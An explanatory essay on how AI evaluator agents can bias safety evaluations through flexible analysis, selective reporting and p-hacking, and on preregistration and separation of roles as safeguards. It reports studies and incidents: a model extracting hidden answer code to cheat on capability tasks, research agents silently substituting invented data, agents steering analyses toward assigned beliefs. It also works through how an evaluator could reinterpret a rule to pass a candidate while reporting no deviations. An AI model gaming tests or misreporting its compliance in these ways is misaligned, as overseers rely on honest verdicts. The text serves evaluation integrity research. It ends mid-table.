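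*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes locking the scores before revealing the names, which doesn't hide any of these cues. The paper acknowledges that a judge might still infer the author from style.

Of these measures, only fixed scoring code makes recognition irrelevant, because an ordinary program has no attitude towards Claude or Gemini. It can compare the test log with the report and flag any report that claims every test passed when one failed. However, it can't interpret phrases its programmers didn't anticipate. It may also treat systems unequally without recognising them, for example if its rules accept one model's usual way of disclosing failures but not another's.

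An evaluator can use code to score the clear cases and send only the ambiguous ones to a judge. If code scores 470 of the 500 tasks, nothing the judge infers about the candidate can affect those verdicts, but the other 30 can still decide the outcome. Suppose the code has found three concealments and the judge would normally find two more. If the judge recognises the candidate and excuses one of those two, the total falls from five to four and the candidate passes.

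## How flexible analysis lets AI research agents reach a preferred result

An evaluator agent that can't tell which system it is testing can still bias the verdict by trying several analyses and reporting the one it prefers. It can do this because of analytic flexibility, the range of defensible choices in measurement and analysis that lets a researcher reach different results from the same system.

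Suppose the judge flags seven concealments in the 500 tasks, three more than the limit allows, and nobody has settled four questions in advance.

| Question | Argument for dropping the flag | Flags dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Is "most tests pass" a concealment? | It admits that some tests failed | 2 |
| Does a run count if the server timed out? | The candidate may not have seen the test results | 1 |
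| Does an omission count if the log doesn't show the candidate opening the test output? | It can't conceal a failure it didn't notice | 1 |
| Do two nearly identical tasks count separately? | They measure the same thing twice | 1 |

If each argument applies to different transcripts, these four yes-or-no choices produce 16 possible analyses. The candidate passes in eight of them, so an agent can reach whichever verdict it prefers and give a respectable reason for each choice.

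Choosing an analysis because it gives the preferred result differs from fabrication, because every transcript is real and every count is correct under its own rules. It also differs from an honest error, such as a script that counts some transcripts twice. A reviewer can find that bug by reading the code, but the 16 analyses can all be free of mistakes. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), which discusses language models as analysts, similarly distinguishes failing to find the truth from letting something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. An agent can let that happen without intending to mislead anyone, for instance by looking for alternative analyses only when it dislikes the result.

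P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) lists typical methods, including suppressing inconvenient experiments, dropping inconvenient observations and choosing convenient statistical models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) points out that a researcher who uses a language model can also adjust its prompt, sampling settings or output format until the desired result appears. An AI agent running a safety evaluation can adjust all three on the model it uses as a judge.

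### The chance of a false pass in 20 attempts

Suppose a candidate should fail, but each of 20 independent, defensible analyses has a 5 percent chance of passing it. The chance that all 20 correctly fail it is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so

*P*(at least one false pass) = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

With the 2.8 percent chance for a system exactly at the limit in the 500-task evaluation, the result would be 43 percent. An agent that reports only the passing analysis hides this, because readers will assume the usual error rate for one analysis still applies.

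Analyses of the same 500 transcripts aren't independent, however. They tend to pass or fail the candidate together, depending on how many errors it happened to conceal in those tasks. This correlation lowers the chance that at least one analysis gives a false pass. Suppose each analysis produces a score that follows a bell curve, and every pair of scores has the same correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false pass in 20 analyses falls from 64 to 34 percent. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 14 percent, still nearly three times the rate for a single analysis. Running the candidate again on 500 new tasks gives nearly independent results, so repeated runs are more likely to produce a false pass than repeated scoring of the same transcripts.

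The documentation for *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for auditing such searches, reports a simulation with correlated analyses. Its developers generated data in which a treatment had no effect, then had a program try defensible analyses in random order until it found a significant result or had tried 60 analyses. The program found one 68 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 95 percent expected if the analyses had been independent. The simulation hasn't been peer reviewed, and it used economic data, where the correlations may differ from those in an evaluation.

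Human analysts can search like this too, but it takes them much longer. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes agents completing in minutes analyses that used to take weeks. In an experiment in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an agent fitted 100 statistical models in about 15 minutes for $1.68.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou tested whether a prior belief alone can steer an agent's analysis on four disputed topics: immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and the link between body weight and the balance of two groups of gut bacteria. For each topic, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one belief and 20 received the opposite belief. All 40 ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same data and instructions to analyse it rigorously. No prompt asked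 for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, with access to its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 models as its finding.

The agents' findings tended to match their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the two groups estimated how much welfare support changes with each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, and their average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points. Human research teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same data, so the agents' gap was about 72 percent as large. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to remove any real connection with welfare attitudes, and the two groups still differed by 0.8 points.

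Because the agents logged every model, the researchers could see how the gap arose. It was close to zero in the first round, grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when each agent chose which model to report. In one case, two agents found almost the same negative relationship between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries explained it and planned further adjustments. Pro-immigration agents were also more likely than anti-immigration agents to measure immigration by new arrivals, which tended to give positive results, and less likely to measure it by the number of immigrants already in a country, which tended to give negative ones.

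Reviewers rarely found serious faults in the reports. A model from a different developer reviewed a summary of each analysis and passed 137 of the 160, and its pass rates didn't differ significantly between opposing beliefs. Three human experts also reviewed each of 40 analyses, and 31 got a pass from at least two of them. The experts often disagreed, so some of the analyses may still have been poor. But even if an analysis is sound, a reviewer who sees only its summary can't tell whether it was picked from 100 analyses or what the other 99 found.

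Miao and colleagues saw a similar gap even when they settled the main definitions in advance by telling every agent which measures of immigration and welfare support to use. The equivalent in the 500-task evaluation would be defining "concealment" but leaving the exclusions and statistics open.

These experiments used social, health and biological data, not results from safety evaluations. Survey data probably allow more analysis choices than a count of concealments, so the effect on a safety evaluation could be smaller. The researchers also assigned the beliefs explicitly, whereas an evaluator agent is more likely to pick up an expectation from its instructions, such as a remark that the candidate is "our most honest model yet".

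### When agents agree to search for significance

According to the documentation for *p-hacking-skills*, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex in 640 sessions on four published social-science papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results and called it misconduct. But both complied when asked for an "upper-bound" estimate, with instructions to try alternative approaches and report the most significant one. They wrote programs that ran through combinations of analysis choices and ranked the results by significance.

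An agent can answer the second request honestly if it reports the estimate as the highest of, say, 200 rather than as the result of a single planned test. A developer acting in good faith might similarly ask an evaluator agent whether a failed candidate would pass under any other reasonable scoring rule. The answer could help explain the failure, but it would be misleading as the official verdict.

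Miao and colleagues note that Asher's agents shifted their results only modestly without such an explicit push. A belief alone was enough to make Miao's agents diverge. This may be because each agent had to fit 100 models and choose one, which gave a slight preference many opportunities to affect the result.

An agent can also change its verdict without changing its statistics. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a guide for software developers, describes a study in which a prompt that invited confirmation raised the share of verdicts supporting a hypothesis from 10 to 90 percent. The agents ran the same analysis but left out rules for reaching a verdict. In the 500-task evaluation, an agent could accurately report seven concealments, leave out the limit of four, and conclude that the candidate was "broadly honest".

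The guide also describes a benchmark in which Codex judged whether published social-science results could be reproduced. A confirmatory prompt raised its accuracy from 62 to 74 percent on reproducible results but lowered it from 90 to 60 percent on irreproducible ones. The prompt made Codex more likely to judge results reproducible without making it better at telling the two kinds apart. A safety evaluator with the same tendency would clear more unsafe systems as well as more safe ones.

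### Selection built into the software

An agent's software can select favourable results even if nobody has given the agent a belief or asked it for a particular answer. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Both generate several candidate experiments and use a scoring step to choose which to develop or report. Researchers normally make this choice using training and validation data, and keep the test data for a final check. If they choose by test score, the reported score will be too high, because they have selected for luck as well as quality.

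Luo and colleagues tested the scoring step with sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst. They reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score, but left the training and validation scores alone. If the scoring step had not used the test scores, its choices would not have changed. But across 200 trials, The AI Scientist v2 chose the best experiment 31.5 percent of the time, down from 82 percent, and the worst 49 percent of the time, up from 0. Agent Laboratory shifted less, choosing the worst experiment 10 percent of the time, up from 1 percent. A careful researcher might also reject an experiment that does well in training and badly on the test, but that would still mean using the test data to choose, so the test would no longer be an independent check.

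Luo and colleagues gave two AI research systems a choice of two equally valid accuracy measures and corrupted the data so that one would look better. The systems did not seem to favor the better-looking measure. When the instructions listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, whether or not it looked better. When the other came first, it usually reported both. This behavior is arbitrary rather than biased, but a person could exploit it by reordering the instructions and keeping the result they liked. Both systems also sometimes replaced the assigned data with a smaller or invented dataset without disclosing it in the paper, which is not a defensible analysis choice.

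A separate AI reviewer that read only the finished papers correctly judged whether they had such problems 51 percent of the time, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the reviewer could also read the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74 percent, though it still wrongly flagged 30 percent of sound projects.

Luo and colleagues used older models, such as o3-mini, and an artificial classification task rather than a safety evaluation. More direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' safety research, in which some agents resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. But the agents were trying to show that their own repairs worked, not deciding whether someone else's system was safe.

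### Measuring the effect of the search

Because agents can log everything they try, researchers can measure how unusual a reported result is. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which compares a reported result with those of many other defensible analyses of the same data:

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result as low or lower) and (share with a result as high or higher)

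A small m-value means that few defensible analyses give a result as extreme as the one reported. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues built a comparison set of 4,392 analyses for about $100. Forty percent of the human teams' statistically significant results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7 percent of the agents'. This suggests selective reporting but doesn't prove it. A human team may have had a good reason for an unusual analysis, and about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried.

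The m-value would not help much with the 16 analyses above, whose counts range from two to seven. Eight of the counts are four or lower and twelve are four or higher, so a reported count of four has an m-value of 1, the most ordinary value possible. Yet the verdict depends entirely on which defensible choices the agent made, and the evaluator would have to publish all 16 counts to show this.

Another approach is to measure how often the whole search produces a false result. In one simulation for *p-hacking-skills*, the best analysis of data with no effect had a p-value of 0.001. A single planned analysis would produce a p-value that low by chance only once in a thousand times. But when the program repeated the search on 200 more datasets with no effect, it found a result at least that strong in about 64 percent of them. *Inference after coding agents* proposes replaying an agent's selection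 of results to correct its p-value, and warns that an agent's caution about p-hacking gives no statistical guarantee.

An evaluator could adapt this by giving the agent 200 simulated sets of results from systems at exactly the 2 percent limit. If the agent passed 40 of them, its false-pass rate would be about 20 percent, whatever rate it reported. The simulated transcripts would need ambiguous summaries and server faults like those in real ones, so that the agent had similar choices to make in its analysis.

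### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

The nonprofit METR (2026) faced an unusually consequential analysis choice in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike the agent experiments, this was a real evaluation of a frontier model, and its results bear on safety decisions. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which measures what a model can do rather than whether it behaves well. The time horizon is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

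GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended heavily on how METR treated its cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
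| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Each treatment can be defended. A model that cheats hasn't solved the task as set, but cheating doesn't show that it couldn't have solved the task honestly, and finding an exploit can take considerable skill. The choice also affects comparisons with other models. An estimate of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A company would prefer that figure if it wanted to show that its model was not dangerously capable, but might prefer 270 hours if it wanted to impress customers.

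METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement, although it could have followed its standard method and reported only 11.3 hours. It used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, rather than these estimates, to conclude that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the model did not reach the lower "High" threshold either. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

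A similar problem could arise in the 500-task evaluation. Suppose the candidate conceals errors in three tasks, and in another 30 it deletes the failing tests and truthfully reports that all remaining tests pass. If the evaluator counts the deletions as concealments, the candidate has 33 concealments and clearly fails. If the evaluator discards those 30 runs as invalid, the candidate has three in 470 and passes. An evaluator following METR's example would publish both counts and decline to call the result a pass.

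## Fixing analysis choices and pass criteria before results are seen

METR already had a standard method for handling cheating attempts when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't have picked the 11.3-hour estimate based on whether it liked the number. Preregistration extends this protection to every choice that could change the verdict. In the 500-task evaluation, the evaluator would decide in advance whether deleting a failing test counts as concealment.

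### What the plan has to fix

The table lists ten things a plan should specify, with possible entries for the 500 tasks. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, divides up its work or makes it check its answers.

| What to fix | Possible entry | What an evaluator could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier of the release candidate | Test several versions and report the most honest |
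| Scaffold | The coding tool and its version number | Add a self-review step that prompts disclosure |
| Prompts | The full text of every instruction | Reword the instructions until the candidate discloses more |
| Compute budget | 50 steps per task | Allow more steps, so that fewer tests fail |
| Scoring rule | The judge's version and its full rubric | Decide later whether "most tests pass" is a concealment |
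| Exclusions | Replace a run only if the server log shows a timeout | Look for faults only in flagged runs |
| Sample size | 500 tasks, with no early stopping | Stop while the count is low |
| Test | An exact binomial test at the 5 percent level | Switch to a more lenient test |
| Pass criterion | Four concealments or fewer | Move the limit to five |
| Action | Release, repeat or retrain, depending on the count | Treat a fail as a reason to try again |

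Each entry has to be specific enough that two people would apply it the same way. With "Exclude technical failures", people could still argue about whether timeouts count. A rule that settles this is "Replace any run in which the server log shows a timeout before the final report with the next task on a reserve list." It also keeps the sample at 500, so the limit of four remains correct.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists such choices for experiments that study how AI agents behave, for example when they negotiate. It groups them into seven categories: agent selection, the agent's scaffold and environment, prompts, experimental design, response processing, analysis and reporting. Even a choice that looks like a technical detail, such as allowing a larger token budget, can change which strategies an agent uses and how well it performs.

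To show how much the choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, in which an arbitrary number shifts a person's estimate towards it. The experiment covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Some combinations showed stronger anchoring than people usually do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could report three models from different companies that happened to agree and call the finding robust. Some of the variation may reflect real differences among the nine models. An evaluator testing the safety of one candidate model has fewer such choices, but still has to choose the prompts, settings and exclusions.

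Under Vaccaro's preregistration template, researchers specify the exact model identifier, every prompt word for word, the token limits, the rules for retries and exclusions, and the statistical test. For a model behind a commercial interface, they also give the date of access, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. If a judge scores the outputs, they specify the judge's version and prompt, and what happens when it refuses to answer. The plan can branch, provided the branches are written in advance. For example, an evaluator could write, "If the candidate passes every test in over 90 percent of pilot tasks, use the harder set", since the candidate has no failures to conceal on tasks where it passes every test.

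*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a broader protocol for AI evaluations in six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The evaluator preregisters at the end of the project plan phase and explains any deviations in the final report. The protocol begins with questions that Vaccaro's template largely treats as settled, such as why the evaluation is being run, who has a stake in it and what could go wrong.

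The two also differ on how much may change after registration. Vaccaro expects researchers to finish their pilot runs before registering and to disclose how many prompts and models they tried. Carro and colleagues schedule pilots after registration and let evaluators adjust the analysis plan after exploring the data, as long as they document the changes. That flexibility is reasonable in a research project but risky when the result is pass or fail. An evaluator agent that sees six concealments during "initial data exploration" can adjust the plan until only four count. Masking the verdicts during exploration, as in a blind analysis, would prevent this.

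Neither document covers the last row of the table. Vaccaro's template requires a decision rule for interpreting a hypothesis test, but not for releasing a model. Carro and colleagues ask for "success criteria", but these mostly concern whether the evaluation worked, for example whether its confidence intervals were narrow enough. Carro and colleagues deliberately leave out deployment decisions because the acceptable error rate depends on the use. An error rate of 1 percent may be fine for an image classifier but catastrophic for a self-driving car. Developers therefore have to add the pass criterion and the resulting action themselves.

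PREP-Eval also has not been tested prospectively. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so there is no evidence yet that using it changes evaluators' conclusions. They warn that it does not suit very short timelines or purely exploratory work. Short timelines may matter less for an AI evaluator, which can draft a detailed plan in minutes, though whether the same agent should write and carry out the plan is a separate question.

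### Why 10 failures in 500 is not enough

Suppose the plan says that the candidate passes with "at most 10 failures in 500", where a failure is a concealed error. That caps the observed rate at 2 percent, not the true one. For a system whose true rate is exactly 2 percent, the chance of *c* failures or fewer is

*P*(*X* ≤ *c*) = Σ C(500, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(500−*k*), summed from *k* = 0 to *c*

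This gives 58 percent for *c* = 10, 6.5 percent for *c* = 5 and 2.8 percent for *c* = 4. The count must therefore be four or lower to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 2 percent.

Confidence limits give the same answer. With 10 failures in 500, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3.4 percent. With five failures it is 2.1 percent, and with four it is 1.8 percent, the only one of the three below the pass threshold.

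The criterion "the failure rate must be below 2 percent" can mean a limit of 10 failures or a limit of 4. If the plan contains only that sentence, the evaluator can choose between them after seeing the count. A candidate with seven failures would pass under the limit of 10 and fail under the limit of 4.

### Who has to prove what

The plan also has to specify the burden of proof. The limit of four failures applies when the evaluator assumes that a candidate is unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise. An evaluator could instead assume that it is safe and fail it only if the evidence shows, with the same 95 percent confidence, that its true failure rate is above 2 percent. The candidate would then pass with up to 15 failures.

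| Rule | Highest passing count | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | At 2% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass only if shown to be below 2% | 4 | 44% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |
| Pass if the observed rate is at most 2% | 10 | 99% | 58% | 11% |
| Fail only if shown to be above 2% | 15 | over 99% | 95% | 57% |

All three rules use the same 2 percent figure, and the first and third use the same confidence level. Yet a system that conceals errors 3 percent of the time almost never passes under the first rule and usually passes under the third.

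The burden of proof also determines who benefits from a small test. If the evaluator has to prove that the candidate is safe, the candidate cannot pass with fewer than 149 tasks, because even a perfect score would leave the upper limit above 2 percent. If the evaluator has to prove that the candidate is unsafe, a small test favours the candidate, which gives a developer in a hurry a reason to test less. With 50 tasks, the candidate would pass with up to three failures, and a system that concealed errors 5 percent of the time would pass in 76 percent of evaluations.

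The drawback of putting the burden on the candidate is that a system with a true rate of 1 percent fails more often than it passes. The remedy is a larger sample or a second attempt, and the plan has to specify either one in advance. For example, the candidate could pass with four failures or fewer, go back for retraining with 16 or more, and get one repeat on 500 new tasks for anything in between. If the limit on the repeat were also four, a system at exactly 2 percent would have a 5.4 percent chance of passing overall, which is slightly too high. With a limit of three on the repeat, the chance is 3.7 percent.

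### What preregistration has achieved elsewhere

Some evidence for preregistration comes from heart research. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Around 2000, researchers began to register their main outcome publicly before the trial, so they could no longer choose it from several after seeing the data.

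This comparison of two periods can't prove that registration caused the fall. Better routine care may also have left less room for new treatments to help. But Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry sponsorship nor the use of placebos explained the fall.

Evidence from psychology is weaker. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, and their researchers more often calculated the sample size they needed, but they didn't report smaller effects or more null results. Vaccaro nevertheless cites this comparison, among other studies, as evidence that preregistered studies tend to report both. Preregistration may therefore improve planning even where it doesn't visibly reduce false positives.

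The effect may be weak partly because researchers often depart from their plans. Aline Claesen and colleagues reported in 2021 that nearly all of 27 preregistered studies in a leading psychology journal had deviated from their plans, and that only one of the studies that deviated had disclosed every change. A deviation may be sensible, as when a server breaks unexpectedly, but readers can't judge a change they don't know about. Deviations are easier to check for when an AI runs the evaluation, because a program can compare the registered settings with the run logs. However, the program can't determine whether a judge applied an ambiguous rubric as its author intended.

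In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Aba Szollosi and colleagues made a deeper objection, that preregistration doesn't improve the theories scientists test. If a theory is vague enough to predict several outcomes, fixing one prediction in advance doesn't make the test more informative, and a scientist with a well-developed theory already has little freedom in what to predict.

This objection applies only partly to a pass-or-fail evaluation. The developer can count how often the candidate conceals errors without a theory of why it does so, but still relies on the assumption that the 500 tasks resemble the candidate's work after release. If the tasks are too easy to prompt concealment, a preregistered count of two is reliable, but it is weak evidence of how the candidate will behave in use.

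A paper can describe analyses as preregistered when they were not. In *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* (2023), John Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had achieved a high replication rate for 16 new findings, and credited practices that included preregistration. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. Among other problems, Protzko and colleagues had claimed to have preregistered all the analyses, but they had not preregistered those behind the headline claim. The retraction removes some of the evidence for preregistration but doesn't show that preregistration fails. It does show that someone has to compare the plan with the report.

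### Secret tests before registration

A clinical trial can't produce results before patients enrol, so a plan dated before enrolment is good evidence that the researchers chose their analysis without seeing results. But an AI model that is already available can be tested at any time. An evaluator agent could run the candidate on the 500 tasks, score the answers under ten rubrics, register a rubric that the candidate passes, and then present a second run as the first. A genuine timestamp on the registration therefore doesn't show that the agent chose the rubric without seeing results.

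Vaccaro discusses an argument by the economist John Horton and colleagues that preregistration brings little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make commitment more necessary, because cost no longer discourages researchers from searching for a good result. This reply supports requiring a commitment but doesn't provide a way to verify it. The template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests and attest that data collection hasn't begun, which makes lying riskier. For an evaluator agent, the developer could also check the server's record of every request to the candidate.

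Using fresh tasks for the registered run makes it less likely that the candidate passes by luck. If it passed the secret test because it happened to conceal few errors in those 500 tasks, it will probably do worse on 500 new ones. Fresh tasks don't correct for a lenient rubric, though, because a rubric that allows "most tests pass" will allow it in any set of tasks.

In June 2026 Thomas and colleagues proposed a way to rule out secret tests when a researcher uses a language model to label data. The researcher develops the method on current models and registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible. The researcher then runs the method on the first eligible model released afterwards, so nobody outside the company that makes that model can have tuned the method to it.

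Thomas and colleagues tested 11 combinations of prompts and settings, some deliberately slanted, on two tasks in which any effect would be false. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews as written by a human or an AI, though all the reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day lower in at least 53 percent of pairs.

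Of 23 successful hacks on the reviews, 17 failed on the next model (73.9 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 53.5 to 87.5). On the diaries, 32 of 44 failed (72.7 percent, interval 58.2 to 83.7). Thomas and colleagues then preregistered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, and xAI released Grok 4.20, the first eligible model, six days later. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

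These percentages need a baseline, because a combination chosen at random would usually fail too. In the published results for the diaries, 44 of 184 valid combinations of model and method (24 percent) crossed the 53 percent line. Hacks that had worked on one model crossed it on the next 27 percent of the time, so searching for a hack gained the researcher almost nothing, which is the protocol's aim. Searching still helped on the reviews, where earlier hacks worked again 26 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for all valid combinations.

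A 27 percent chance of a false result is still far too high for a safety verdict. Much of it comes from the low pass mark, since a model guessing at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31 percent of the time. The protocol limits the search for a favourable method, but it can't make up for a weak statistical test. The protocol doesn't seem to hide real effects, though. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a true difference, the next model detected it about as often as a repeat with the same model did.

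### When an unreleased system qualifies

The protocol's condition is that whoever writes the plan has had no access to the system. A release candidate may not meet it, even though the public can't use the system yet, because a developer's own evaluator agent may have had access for weeks.

An outside institute meets the condition if it registers its plan before the developer grants access. The developer can meet it by registering before training has produced a version worth testing, or by keeping the candidate away from the agent until the plan is final. Access to an earlier version weakens the protection, because a rubric the agent tuned on last week's version will probably suit the candidate too. Thomas and colleagues found that at least half of hacks failed to transfer even between successive models from one company, but the samples were small and the models were separate releases.

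The evaluator could also apply the protocol to the judge, by registering the rubric and scoring the transcripts with the first eligible judge model released afterwards. This would guard against a prompt that exploits a quirk of one judge, but not against a plainly lenient instruction such as "do not count partial disclosures", because any good judge will follow it.

If the developer can read the plan, registering early also gives it more time to train the candidate on those tests. Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to share a preregistration only with a secure third party or a review board. An evaluator could deposit the tasks and rubric this way and publish them after the verdict.

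### A preregistered safety study in practice

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) combined preregistration, blinding and a log of deviations in one large study of whether a model's safety scores hold when it works inside a scaffold. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, answered questions from four benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether a model refuses the right requests. After exclusions, 60,112 scored runs remained.

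In the plan, Gringras registered a margin of 2 percentage points. A scaffold would count as harmless only if the data showed that its effect lay within that margin. In one scaffold, the model worked in steps with simple tools. In another, it revised its answer after criticism from a second copy of itself. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, an effect that was statistically significant but within the margin. Without the margin, an evaluator could have decided after seeing the results whether to call these effects "significant harm" or "negligible".

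The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model in a separate call and combines the answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points, with an interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

Blinding played a smaller role, because ordinary code scored the multiple-choice answers that made up 80.7 percent of the runs. Before the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, saw the other responses, the pipeline removed traces of the scaffold and anything that identified the model. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the six models, so the judge could still have recognized a related model by its style. When GPT-5.2 rescored a sample of 200 responses, it agreed with 90 percent of the retained scores overall, but on the benchmark that needed a judge, agreement beyond chance was only 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

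Gringras published a log of the differences between the plan and the study, and described others in the text. The main ones were:

| Registered | Carried out |
|---|---|
| Five models | Six models |
| Up to 2,048 tokens per answer in scaffolds, 1,024 without | 1,024 for all, through a configuration error |
| A regression with a separate baseline for each question | A simpler regression that allows for repeated questions |
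| About 1,000 to 2,000 alternative analyses | 18 main and 384 exploratory ones |
| New questions for a follow-up experiment | 600 questions already used in the main study, without the registered tests |

Readers can see from the log that the token limit was wrong, but not what the scores would have been with the right one. Of the 625 empty responses that Gringras excluded, 519 had reached the output limit. An evaluator also has to verify the model version as well as record it. In 2,000 sycophancy runs, the service supplied Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras excluded them all, which left Gemini 3 Pro with no sycophancy score.

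The most instructive mistake was in the plan itself. The registered "sycophancy" questions tested factual knowledge rather than flattery of the user. One, for example, asked whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. Gringras noticed after data collection had begun, added a proper sycophancy set through an addendum, and kept the original questions as a control unrelated to safety. Following the plan strictly would have meant measuring factual knowledge instead of sycophancy. As predicted, criticism from a second copy reduced sycophancy, by 2.1 points, but this result comes from the replacement questions, so it deserves a little less weight than a prediction tested exactly as first registered. Someone who read 20 of the original questions before registration would probably have caught the error.

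Much of the 7.3-point drop seems to come from how the scaffold presented the questions rather than from a change in the models' values. Map-reduce usually removed the multiple-choice options before passing on the parts of a question, so the calls that processed those parts never saw them. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness, four of five models regained between 40 and 91 percent of what they had lost, and Llama 4 regained nothing.

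A separate experiment found that the answer format can change how models rank. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 did best with multiple choice, at 57 percent against 42 for Opus 4.6. When the models answered in their own words, Opus did best, at 75 percent against 60. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because code scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge scored the others. Still, a developer that hadn't fixed the format in advance could choose which of the two models looked safer.

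Gringras built the evaluation pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Among the five models that completed all four benchmarks, Opus scored highest without a scaffold, at 85.2 percent, followed by GPT-5.2 at 73.4 percent. That lead doesn't show that the pipeline favoured Opus, whose score also fell more than any other model's under map-reduce. When Opus is excluded, the map-reduce effect shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the two small effects are no longer significant.

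Leaving out Opus's scores checks whether they drive the result, but it can't reveal a flaw Opus introduced into the code that affects the other five models. Preregistration had fixed the hypotheses and the main comparisons, but it didn't cover many small decisions in the code, including the wrong token limit, which nobody intended. Gringras released the code and called for an independent team to repeat the study with a pipeline built by a different model. An evaluator could also register a checksum of its finished code with the plan so that anyone could detect a later change, although this wouldn't remove a flaw already in the code.

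## Separating the author of the plan from the AI that carries it out

A checksum shows whether anyone has changed a plan, but not whether the evaluator followed it. Suppose an evaluator agent writes the plan for the 500 tasks and includes a rule to replace any run "affected by a server fault". The judge then flags five concealments, one over the limit. The agent notices that the server was slow during one of the five runs, counts this as a fault, replaces the run and reports no deviations from the plan. The plan's checksum still matches, and the report is arguably true.

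The agent could do this because it chose the wording, interpreted it and reported on its own compliance. Giving any of these jobs to someone else would have made the false pass less likely. For example, a different author might have defined a fault as a timeout in the server log.

Companies face the same conflict when they report on their own models. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic as conceding that, although its safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

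### What two coding agents did with their own plans

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment in which one agent's supportive verdicts rose from 10 to 90 percent. The researchers gave Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (using GPT-5.5) the survey data that 73 human teams had used to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In each run, the agent wrote a research plan, wrote and ran the code, and wrote a conclusion, without human help or memory of other runs.

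Each agent did 20 runs with neutral instructions and 20 with instructions to try defensible approaches and select "the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". The researchers read each conclusion and recorded whether it supported the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to favour the hypothesis | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to favour the hypothesis |
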